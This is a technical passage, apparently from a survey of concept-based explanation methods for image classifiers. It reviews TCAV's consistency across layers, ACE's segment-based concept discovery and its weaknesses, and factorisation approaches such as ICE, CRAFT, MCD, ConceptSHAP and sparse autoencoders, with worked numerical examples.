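The means correspond to about 92 to 93 per cent of layers agreeing with the majority. If the direction of a concept's effect were random in each of eight layers, the mean score would be only about 0.27. But in a substantial minority of cases, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In one Elements network, "cross" appeared to raise the logit for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although the CAVs in both layers separated shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy. In the ResNet50, "striped" counted towards "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

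The CAVs may represent different parts of a concept in different layers. Pictures generated to match the CAVs for "car" showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later layers. If so, different scores from two layers can both be right, because they measure slightly different things.

Later methods try to remove the disagreement. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the CAVs from several layers into one shared vector, then translates it back into a vector for each layer. Its training objective directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so some of the improvement in agreement is built in. A second term keeps the new vectors close to the originals, but the objective does not check whether the score the layers agree on is correct. If the layers represent different parts of a concept, the method also removes information about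 where they differ.

*E-TCAV* reports that the last few layers mostly agree if the analyst uses pattern-based CAVs. It measures agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores. Agreement with the penultimate layer was mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers before it, across five datasets and four types of network. Layers with an agreement of 0.75 can still lead to contradictory conclusions, for example if their scores are 0.6 and 0.35. If the penultimate layer's score were 0 or 1 at random, the expected agreement would be 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues avoided such all-or-nothing scores by leaving out layers followed only by linear steps.

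### Where the concept appears

To find out which positions in a convolutional layer's grid matter, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the flattened CAV back into a grid and calculate the Euclidean length of the vector of channel entries at each position. They call these lengths *spatial norms*. For example, a position with the entries 0.3 and −0.4 has a spatial norm of 0.5, while averaging the entries would give only −0.05 and hide their influence. Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity.

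When striped objects could appear anywhere in the examples, the spatial norms averaged over many CAVs were even across the grid. Individual CAVs had uneven norms, and the pattern varied with the comparison pictures. When the striped objects appeared only on the left, the norms were concentrated there. The researchers couldn't move the stripes in real photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges, and the norms were again concentrated in the part left visible.

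CAVs can be used to test whether a network treats left and right alike. The user makes one CAV from pictures with stripes on the left and another from pictures with stripes on the right, then compares their TCAV scores. The scores can differ only if the activations preserve position and the logit depends on it. If the rest of the network only averages each channel over the whole grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages, the logit's gradient is the same at every position. A CAV for stripes on the left and its exact mirror image would then have the same sensitivity.

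The researchers tried this on a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the scores for stripes and triangles on the left were high, while the scores for the same concepts on the right were often indistinguishable from those of random CAVs. This was correct, because the class was designed to depend on position. An image transformer showed a similar but much smaller difference. If a user finds no difference in a network whose rules are unknown, the test may have been too weak to detect one.

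### A melanoma classifier

To show how these problems combine, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. They tested 12 medical concepts labelled by experts, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possibly misleading cues: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They used 70 pictures and 30 comparison sets for each concept.

With random comparison pictures, the CAVs for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. The researchers then used pictures in which experts had marked the feature as absent, which raised accuracy to 60 to 75 per cent. The CAVs for the misleading cues reached 80 to 90 per cent.

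The TCAV scores alone gave no sign that some of the CAVs were weak. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the medical scores agreed across layers. The scores were also much the same whether the comparison pictures were random or marked "absent", even though some of the CAVs that used random pictures were barely better than guessing. Agreement across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the CAVs in every layer come from the same 70 concept pictures, and an accidental feature of those pictures could affect all the layers in the same way.

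The researchers expected concepts with opposite meanings to have dissimilar CAVs. But with the "absent" pictures as the comparison set, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine of 0.11. Its cosine with every other concept was zero or negative. The pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures. The researchers suspect it arose because both concepts shared the same comparison set.

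This is to be expected because both CAVs separate lesions with visible vascular structures from lesions without them, so both partly represent the presence of such structures. A relative CAV for irregular against regular structures would cancel this shared part. The researchers did not try one, and concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

The results for the misleading cues were more usable but still inconclusive. In earlier layers, the spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as expected. The norms for dark borders were high only at the top, so the researchers randomly flipped the example pictures and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved, and more layers gave significant scores, but the norms remained lopsided. There was weak evidence that the network responded to dark corners. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence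 on the melanoma prediction in one layer and a negative influence in another, although the two layers' CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Recommended checks

Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs for several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and inspecting the spatial norms. They also warn that a high score may come from an entangled concept. They reviewed papers that applied CAVs to medical images and standard image collections, and found that almost none had checked for these problems. Those few only compared several layers.

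They don't conclude that people should stop using CAVs, because the same properties can provide information about a network or its data. Position-specific CAVs can show whether a network responds differently to the two sides of a picture. Similarities between CAVs can reveal links between concepts, including unintended ones in the example pictures. In the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road.

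## Discovering concepts from image segments with ACE

In all the tests described so far, a person chose the concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wanted to avoid this step, because the list of possible concepts is endless and people may not think of the right ones. Their algorithm, ACE, takes candidate concepts from pictures of the class itself and scores each candidate with TCAV. The researchers set three requirements for a discovered concept:

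- **Meaningfulness:** a single example makes sense on its own, as a patch of fur does and a pixel does not, and different people give it similar meanings.
- **Coherency:** the examples look alike and differ from the examples of other concepts.
- **Importance:** the network needs the concept to predict the class correctly.

Meaningfulness and coherency concern what people see, and only importance concerns the network. The TCAV score measures importance imperfectly because it ignores the size of a concept's effect.

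### The algorithm on one class

To explain the class "police van" in the Inception-V3 network, ACE starts with 50 training photographs of police vans.

1. **Cutting.** A fast algorithm called SLIC divides each photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. ACE runs it three times to get 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments can capture textures and large ones whole objects. This makes 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 for the class.
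2. **Resizing.** ACE surrounds each segment with grey, enlarges it to the network's input size and records its activation at a late layer.
3. **Clustering.** A method called *k*-means sorts the activations into 25 groups. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps.
4. **Filtering.** ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre, or at most 1,000 of the 7,250. It also drops groups that are small or come from only a few photographs.
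5. **Scoring.** Each remaining group serves as a set of concept examples for TCAV, with random pictures for comparison.

ACE outputs a ranked list of segment groups, which a person then has to name. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were among the top concepts, while the asphalt under the vans was unimportant.

### How people judged the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen classes and tested the results on 30 people. In one test, participants saw six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled ones. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time.

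In another test, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They also described it in one word, and on average 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

The segments in each group clearly have something visible in common, but these tests were easy. A participant can find the odd one out if five segments resemble each other more than they resemble the sixth, and ACE had already removed the least typical segments.

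Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked annotators harder questions about ACE's results for pictures of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The annotators accepted 53 per cent of ACE's patches as good reasons for recognising the subject. They judged two patches from the same concept to be similar only 31 per cent of the time. The six other methods in the study scored 32 to 43 per cent on a comparable question, so the low figure partly reflects a strict test. The question about good reasons also penalised background patches, even if the network relied on them.

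### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new pictures from the same classes and matched each segment to the most similar concept. They then added or removed concepts, starting with those with the highest TCAV scores. With only the top five concepts, the network recovered about 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly.

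This test counts the concepts removed but ignores how much of the picture they cover. The largest segments can contain most of an object, and removing those would make any classifier fail. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore measured accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and filled the gaps with more realistic content than grey patches. Accuracy fell less steeply when ACE's concepts were removed than when MCD's were. The comparison favoured MCD somewhat, because it ranks concepts separately for each picture, while ACE has only one ranking per class. In a similar test on another network, *FACE* (2025) found that ACE scored substantially lower than methods that factorise activations instead of cutting up pictures.

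Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise a class from its top concepts without the usual arrangement of parts. For each class, they made 100 pictures by placing segments of the four top concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these pictures correctly in 20 classes, and more than 40 per cent correctly in over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the segments contain information the network can use. But Ghorbani and colleagues did not report the same test with low-ranked concepts, so the result is weak evidence about whether the ranking is right.

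### The basketball jersey

For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48. Results like this justify automatic discovery, because someone choosing concepts in advance might have tested the ball, the hoop and the court without thinking of clothing.

It is less certain that jerseys matter *more* than the ball, because the ball ranked first when Schrouff and colleagues accounted for the size of the effect.

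The name "jersey" is also a human interpretation. The segments may share bright cloth, large numbers and bare arms, and the network could be responding to any of these, even if everyone agrees that the segments show jerseys. To find out which, a researcher could edit the photographs, for example by removing the numbers or replacing the jerseys with plain shirts of the same colour, and check how the basketball logit changes.

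### Segments that ignore the network

Vielhaben and colleagues object that ACE segments images without using the network. SLIC follows edges in colour and brightness, so a segment may split a pattern that the network treats as a unit. ACE also can't isolate a property that isn't a patch of pixels, such as symmetry or the number of wheels. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be difficult to extract.

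Resizing the segments creates a further problem. Inception-V3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so if an image is split into 80 segments, the average segment has about the area of a 33 by 33 square. ACE has to enlarge it roughly ninefold in each direction and may also distort its shape. The network has probably seen few blurred, distorted patches on a grey background during training, so its activations for them may not match those for the same feature in a real photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the fill colour can also introduce a bias.

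Size matters especially in factory inspection, where a small hole may be normal and a larger one a defect. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, tested ACE on a network that detected defective metal castings with 100 per cent accuracy. The people who labelled the castings had mainly looked for pinholes, tiny pores in the metal. In three runs with different segment sizes, ACE found yellow lines along an edge of the part but no concept that specifically showed pinholes.

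The researchers' own method, SPACE, cuts pictures into equal squares and keeps those that a saliency map marks as important. It then repeats each square like a tile instead of enlarging it. SPACE found the pinholes, the yellow lines and some letters on the back of the part. An expert explained that the defective parts came from a different mould, so the lines and letters showed which parts were defective. The network might therefore not have needed the pinholes, and ACE's failure to find them may not be an error.

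### Padded segments against whole pictures

A test on photographs of concrete gives clearer evidence, because cracks were the only significant difference between the two classes. The network was 99.9 per cent accurate. In each run, SPACE returned one concept, which showed cracks and scored 1. ACE's highest score was 0.61, and most of its concepts that contained cracks scored close to 0, as if cracks counted against the class "cracked".

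Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the segmentation, padding and enlargement. They also criticise the comparison images. ACE compares padded, enlarged segments with whole photographs, so the CAV may represent the padding as well as the concept.

For example, suppose one unit in a layer responds to cracks and another to grey padding, with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂. The average activation is (1, 1) for segments with cracks and (0, 0) for whole photographs, so the difference of means is (1, 1). If the logit for "cracked" is *a*₁ − 2*a*₂, it falls along this direction, and the TCAV score is 0 even though cracks raise the logit. If the whole photographs were replaced with random segments prepared in the same way as the concept segments, the comparison average would be (0, 1). The difference of means would then be (1, 0) and the score would be 1. SPACE prepares its comparison pictures this way,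 and a user of ACE could do the same.

ACE also has TCAV's other weaknesses. The concrete test used the network's last dense layer, so a score of 0.61 means only that about 61 per cent of the runs were positive. False alarms from the significance test also matter more here, because ACE may apply the test to 25 groups per class.

### Clusters and settings

Clustering works only if the network's activations are a good measure of similarity. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) describes a test of ACE on networks trained on small photographs and simple drawings instead of ImageNet. The resulting groups had almost no consistency and often mixed unrelated pieces of background and object. People would find these groups incoherent, but they could still reflect what the network treats as similar. ACE's requirement that concepts be coherent can therefore conflict with faithfulness to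 the network.

The number of groups is also a choice, and *k*-means set to 25 produces 25 groups whether the class has five recurring patterns or fifty. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or the algorithm had split one concept into three.

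Whether ACE finds a concept can depend on the number of segments per image. Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested a network that recognised metal nuts with coloured marks. ACE found the red marks when it cut each picture into 15 or 200 segments, but not when it used 50. The standard version of ACE reduces the risk of missing a concept by combining segments of several sizes. On the same nut images, it returned about ten usable concepts per run, and roughly half of them showed the relevant features.

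The filters can remove exactly the kind of cue that a user hopes to discover. ACE keeps a group only if it meets one of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and the group has more segments than there are photographs.
- The group has more than twice as many segments as there are photographs.

Suppose 5 of the 50 photographs contain a small watermark. The group of watermark segments would fail the first two conditions, and would need more than 100 segments to meet the third. ACE would probably discard the group, even if the watermark determined the network's answer for those five pictures. The user might not notice, because ACE does not measure how much of the network's behaviour its concepts cover together, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations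 in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ACE recovered the correct concepts less accurately than the paper's own method on artificial pictures with known concepts.

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool that lets users change these settings, including the layer, the number of segments and groups, and the number of CAVs per concept. It defaults to 10 groups per class, compared with ACE's 25. The tool extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes of the GoogLeNet network and grouped them by similarity across classes. For example, stripes linked "zebra" with "lionfish".

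The tool can also help users find errors in the data. For the class "tiger cat", tiger stripes had the most negative influence of all the concepts. This seemed strange until users looked at the photographs and saw that some showed mislabelled tigers. In a study with ten non-experts in deep learning, a couple of participants discovered these wrong labels without being prompted. But participants also got stuck on concepts whose segments had no recognisable pattern.

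One participant asked why the letters "police" counted against "police van" in the pictures on screen. In Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis of Inception-V3, the same letters counted in favour of the class. Both results may be right, because the networks, layers and numbers of groups differed. To find out whether the network or the settings caused the difference, a user would have to run both networks with the same settings, then vary the settings and see which concepts' scores stay the same.

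## Discovering concepts by factorising activations

Whereas ACE starts from image segments, factorisation starts from the network's activations.

### The common form

Suppose a table A holds one layer's activations for many images, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. A factorisation approximates A by the product of two smaller tables, A ≈ UV. Each row of V is a direction that serves as a candidate concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. For 1,000 images, 2,048 units and 10 concepts, A has about 2 million entries, while U and V together have about 30,000. U and V can reproduce A well only if the same patterns recur in many images.

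As Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out, several discovery methods solve this same problem. They all minimise the squared difference between A and UV, but restrict the two tables differently:

- ***k*-means**, the clustering method in ACE, allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere, so each input belongs to exactly one concept.
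- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires the directions in V to be perpendicular, and allows negative amounts.
- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** forbids negative numbers in both U and V.

For example, a layer with three units might produce the activation (2, 1, 0) for a picture of a wheel, (0, 1, 2) for a police logo and (2, 2, 2) for a picture with both. With two concepts, the methods give these results:

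| | Activation | *k*-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | | (2, 1.5, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Second direction | | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Amounts in the wheel picture | (2, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Amounts in the logo picture | (0, 1, 2) | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Amounts in the picture with both | (2, 2, 2) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table omits PCA's scaling of each direction to length 1. *k*-means must put the third picture in one of the two groups, although the other fits equally well. PCA reproduces all three activations exactly, but its first direction mixes the wheel and the logo, and its second subtracts one from the other. NMF also reproduces them exactly, and its directions are the wheel and the logo, because NMF can only add parts together, so they cannot cancel each other.

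The example suits NMF because each object also appears alone. If a layer with two units produced only the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), NMF could fit them perfectly using either those two vectors or (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its directions. So the data and the requirement that no number be negative don't always determine a unique set of concepts.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the last layer of three networks, using ten classes and 16,000 images per class. These are the results for ResNet50:

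| | PCA | *k*-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of zeros in U | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

PCA has the smallest error, as a theorem guarantees for any given number of directions, but its concepts change most when the images change. The researchers prefer NMF as a compromise. Even PCA has a relative error of 0.54, so the part it misses is about half as long as the activation itself. PCA can also overlook a feature that every image of a class shares, such as a dog's head, because it finds directions in which the images vary.

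### ICE: rebuilding the prediction from its parts

ACE cannot turn its concepts back into a prediction, so users cannot tell how much its explanation leaves out. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed ICE to solve this problem. ICE applies NMF to the grid of activations from a convolutional layer, treating every position in every image as a separate row of A. U then maps where each concept appears in each image.

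To measure what is missing, ICE multiplies U and V to rebuild the activations, runs the rest of the network on them and compares the new prediction with the original. The calculation is simplest at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet50, which average the activations over all positions and then take a weighted sum. There, each concept's contribution to a class logit is its average amount in the image times a fixed concept weight. If the class weights for "police van" are (1, 0, 2), the wheel direction (2, 1, 0) has a concept weight of 2 and the logo direction (0, 1, 2) has a concept weight of 4. In a photograph with an average of 0.5 wheels and 0.25 logos, each concept adds 1 to the logit. The full logit is the sum of the concept contributions, the bias and the effect of the activations that NMF did not reproduce.

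Zhang and colleagues tested this on two ResNet50 networks, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA reproduced the predictions best, NMF came close, and *k*-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the activations rebuilt by PCA or NMF lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent. Only the top five classes were candidates, which made the test easier than ordinary classification.

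In a separate study with 157 participants, each trial showed an image with one concept highlighted and example pictures for five concepts from the same class. Participants had to pick the matching concept, and random guesses would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

| Network | NMF (% correct) | *k*-means (% correct) | PCA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
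| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than *k*-means only for Inception-V3. PCA gave the most accurate reconstructions, but people found its concepts the hardest to match. On ImageNet, participants were about as confident with PCA's concepts as with NMF's, so their impression of understanding a concept was a poor guide to how well they could match it. The study did not test ACE directly, because its *k*-means version grouped positions in the activation grid instead of image segments.

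Contributions don't add up as neatly in earlier layers, because the rest of the network isn't linear. Suppose a logit is the product of the amounts of two concepts, and an image contains 1 of each, so the logit is 1. Adding either concept to an empty image leaves the logit at 0, which suggests that each contributes 0, but removing either from the full image lowers the logit by 1, which suggests that each contributes 1. Kůr and colleagues prove that rules like these for measuring contributions agree, and add up exactly to the rebuilt logit, when the logit is a weighted sum of the concept amounts. They also bound the error in other cases, but with a non-linear decoder on ResNet50, the bound was a hundred to a thousand or more times larger than the actual error.

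### CRAFT: choosing the layer, the importance and the location

Different concepts may merge into one direction by the end of a network, because the network brings together images of the same class. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by factorising activations at more than one layer. The method takes rectangular crops from images that the network assigns to a class, including wrongly classified ones. Many networks train on crops, so these are less unusual inputs than ACE's padded segments. CRAFT then averages each crop's activations over all positions and applies NMF. If a concept is hard to understand, the user takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

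To test the splitting of concepts into sub-concepts, the researchers asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops. Experts succeeded 70 per cent of the time for the original concepts and 75 per cent for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. The other participants scored 61 and 67 per cent, a difference that just reached statistical significance. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or with the larger concept, about three quarters of each group chose the sub-concept.

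CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a measure based on variation. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how much the output *Y* varies. The importance of concept *i* is its *total Sobol index*,

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all multipliers except *m*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the average variance left in *Y* when every concept except *i* is held fixed. If *Y* = 3*m*₁ + *m*₂, the two indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If *Y* = *m*₁*m*₂, each is about 0.57, and they add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the concepts.

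Unlike the TCAV score, the Sobol index distinguishes large effects from small ones, but it does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. For *Y* = 3*m*₁ − *m*₂, the indices are again 0.9 and 0.1, although the second concept now lowers the output. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices reduced the class logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. This test somewhat favours the Sobol index, because both involve changing the amounts of concepts.

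A saliency map could locate a concept in the image by showing which pixels affect the concept's amount. This requires a gradient, but NMF finds the amounts by search, so there is no formula to differentiate. CRAFT instead uses *implicit differentiation*, which calculates how the solution must change to remain optimal when the activation changes. With a single direction *v*, the best amount *u* satisfies (*a* − *uv*) · *v* = 0. If the activation *a* changes by a small Δ*a*, *u* must change by (Δ*a* · *v*)/(*v* · *v*) to keep the equation true. The same reasoning works for several concepts with non-negative amounts, and backpropagation then carries the gradient from the activation to the pixels.

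In one example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT highlighted the ground as a concept the researchers called "dirt" and the astronaut's trousers as one they called "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

The main test of CRAFT measured whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied images, the network's answers and the explanations, then predicted the network's answers for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

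| Task | Best saliency-type method | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most in the husky task, where the network relied on a bias that people could recognise from the explanation. Average accuracy there rose from 62 to 94 per cent. In the leaves task, CRAFT was hardly better than the best saliency method, and in the fox task, participants who saw its concepts did worse than those who saw no explanations.

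A concept's importance can also differ between images of one class. In their later comparison of factorisation methods, Fel and colleagues used NMF to find the most important concept for each image. For "lemon", the most important concept was the texture of the peel in about 90 per cent of the images. When it was a pile of round yellow objects instead, the network was correct only about 40 per cent of the time. The peel texture also explained why the network had labelled an orange "lemon".

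### MCD: concepts with more than one direction

ICE and CRAFT represent each concept as a single direction, but some properties need more than one. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which requires at least two directions. In multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a *subspace*, which contains every combination of several directions.

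MCD first writes each position's activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. An activation for fur is likely to be a combination of other fur activations, so the algorithm groups activations that help reproduce one another. It then applies PCA within each group to find the directions that span the group's subspace, which represents a concept. As long as the subspaces don't overlap, any activation splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a remainder outside all of them. At the last layer, multiplying each part by the class weights gives its contribution to the logit.

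The method also measures how much of a class's weight vector *w* lies within the concepts:

η = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²

Here *w*⊥ is the part of *w* perpendicular to all the concepts. For weights of (2, 1, 2) and concepts that cover only the first two units, *w*⊥ is (0, 0, 2) and η is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. This score needs no test images, but it counts weights even for directions in which real activations hardly vary.

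On ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach an η of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. MCD therefore leaves a person fewer concepts to inspect and name, but it uses more dimensions in total. Its concepts had 44 dimensions on average, so five of them use more than 200. The size of the subspaces matters as much as their number, because a single concept covering the whole space would reach an η of 1 and explain nothing. With *k*-means in place of its own grouping method, MCD needed only 2.7 concepts, but the researchers found them broad and hard to tell apart.

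The scores also depend on how a network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts gave an η of 0.89 for one ResNet50 and 0.49 for another trained with a newer procedure.

Vielhaben and colleagues add nothing to make the concepts easier to understand, because such additions could make the network look more understandable than it is. They acknowledge that non-experts may find the results confusing.

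### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

*Completeness* measures how much of a network's performance a set of concepts can account for. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* defines it as

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

To find the accuracy from the concepts alone, the analyst scores how strongly each part of an input matches each concept and sets weak scores to zero. A small additional network learns to turn these scores back into activations, and the unchanged later layers of the original network turn the activations into a prediction. If the original network is 90 per cent accurate, guessing is 10 per cent accurate and the concepts alone give 74 per cent, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.8.

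Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and may not divide naturally among them. Suppose a network answers "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept appears independently in half of the inputs. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each concept has a completeness of 0 by itself, but the two together have a completeness of 1.

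*ConceptSHAP* divides the total using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings. It adds the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each concept its average contribution. For *m* concepts, the value of concept *i* is

*s*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other concepts, |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*, and η now stands for completeness.

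Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, B alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9.

| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The values add up to 0.9. A concept that never changes the completeness of any set gets 0, and two interchangeable concepts get equal values. Duplicates therefore share the credit. If B were an exact copy of A, the two together would have the same completeness as either alone, 0.6, and each would get 0.3. A low ConceptSHAP value can mean that a concept matters little or that the set contains another very similar concept.

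The paper also presents a discovery method that searches directly for a complete set. Its objective rewards correct predictions from the concepts, requires each concept to lie close to a group of image patches or phrases, and penalises similarity between concepts. The researchers tested it on artificial pictures with 15 possible shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Participants identified all five relevant shapes from the patches nearest to each concept, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with *k*-means and 3.0 with ACE. The comparison methods were at a disadvantage because they do not use the labels to find concepts.

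On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the method started with 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Calculating ConceptSHAP exactly for 53 concepts would require computing the completeness of about 9 quadrillion sets of concepts, so larger analyses have to rely on estimates.

The method also worked on text. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two were nearest to mostly negative phrases and two to mostly positive ones. Adding five phrases from the first negative concept to each test review lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding phrases from one of the positive concepts raised it to 0.68. This is good evidence that the network responds to the phrases, but it doesn't show that each concept has a distinct meaning. The four ConceptSHAP values should add up to the completeness of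 0.97 but add up to 0.90, so at least one of the published figures is inexact.

### Complete concepts can still be meaningless

It is easy to construct a complete set of concepts that nobody can understand. The individual units of a layer contain everything that the later layers receive, so together they are complete even if no unit has a recognisable meaning. Even a single concept can be complete and tell us little. In a two-class network, the last layer's weights define one direction that determines every answer, but this direction only means "whatever the network classifies as positive". The four film-review concepts are therefore less informative than their completeness of 0.97 suggests.

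Completeness based on accuracy doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. If a network and its concept-based copy are each 90 per cent accurate but make mistakes on different images, the completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20 per cent of images.

Kůr and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the outputs themselves instead of the accuracies. They prove that

incompleteness ≤ prediction error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

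Here, the prediction error is the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the rebuilt activations, *L* is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change in the activations, and incompleteness is the smallest output error that any function of the concepts could achieve. A method that reproduces the activations accurately therefore retains what the network needs for its outputs. At the last layer of a ResNet50, the prediction error was about a quarter of this bound, because most of what the factorisations left out lay in directions that hardly affect the outputs. The researchers stress that their guarantees do not cover whether the concepts mean anything to people.

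### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT usually extract a few dozen concepts from one class. A *sparse autoencoder* can use a much larger set of directions, called a dictionary, for all inputs. The dictionary often has more directions than the layer has units, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Training encourages the autoencoder to use only a few of them for each input. Such a large dictionary makes sense if the network represents more features than it has units, with each unit contributing to several features, which researchers call *superposition*.

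A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder calculates the amounts *u* from the activation *a*, and a decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those amounts:

*u* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*)

*â* = *uV* + *c*

During training, the computer adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise the average of

*L* = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *u*ⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, as in the other factorisations. The second penalises the total amount of all concepts, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The directions in *V* normally have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the directions very long.

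For example, suppose a dictionary for two units contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can reproduce the activation (2, 2) using amounts of 2 for each of the first two directions, or 2.83 for the third. Both are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.40 for the first solution and 0.28 for the second, so training favours the single direction. The penalty also makes the amounts slightly too small, because reducing 2.83 to 2.78 increases the squared error by 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Another version avoids this by limiting the number of active concepts instead of penalising their amounts. Fel and colleagues' comparison uses this version, in which a neural network produces U and at most *K* of its entries can be nonzero.

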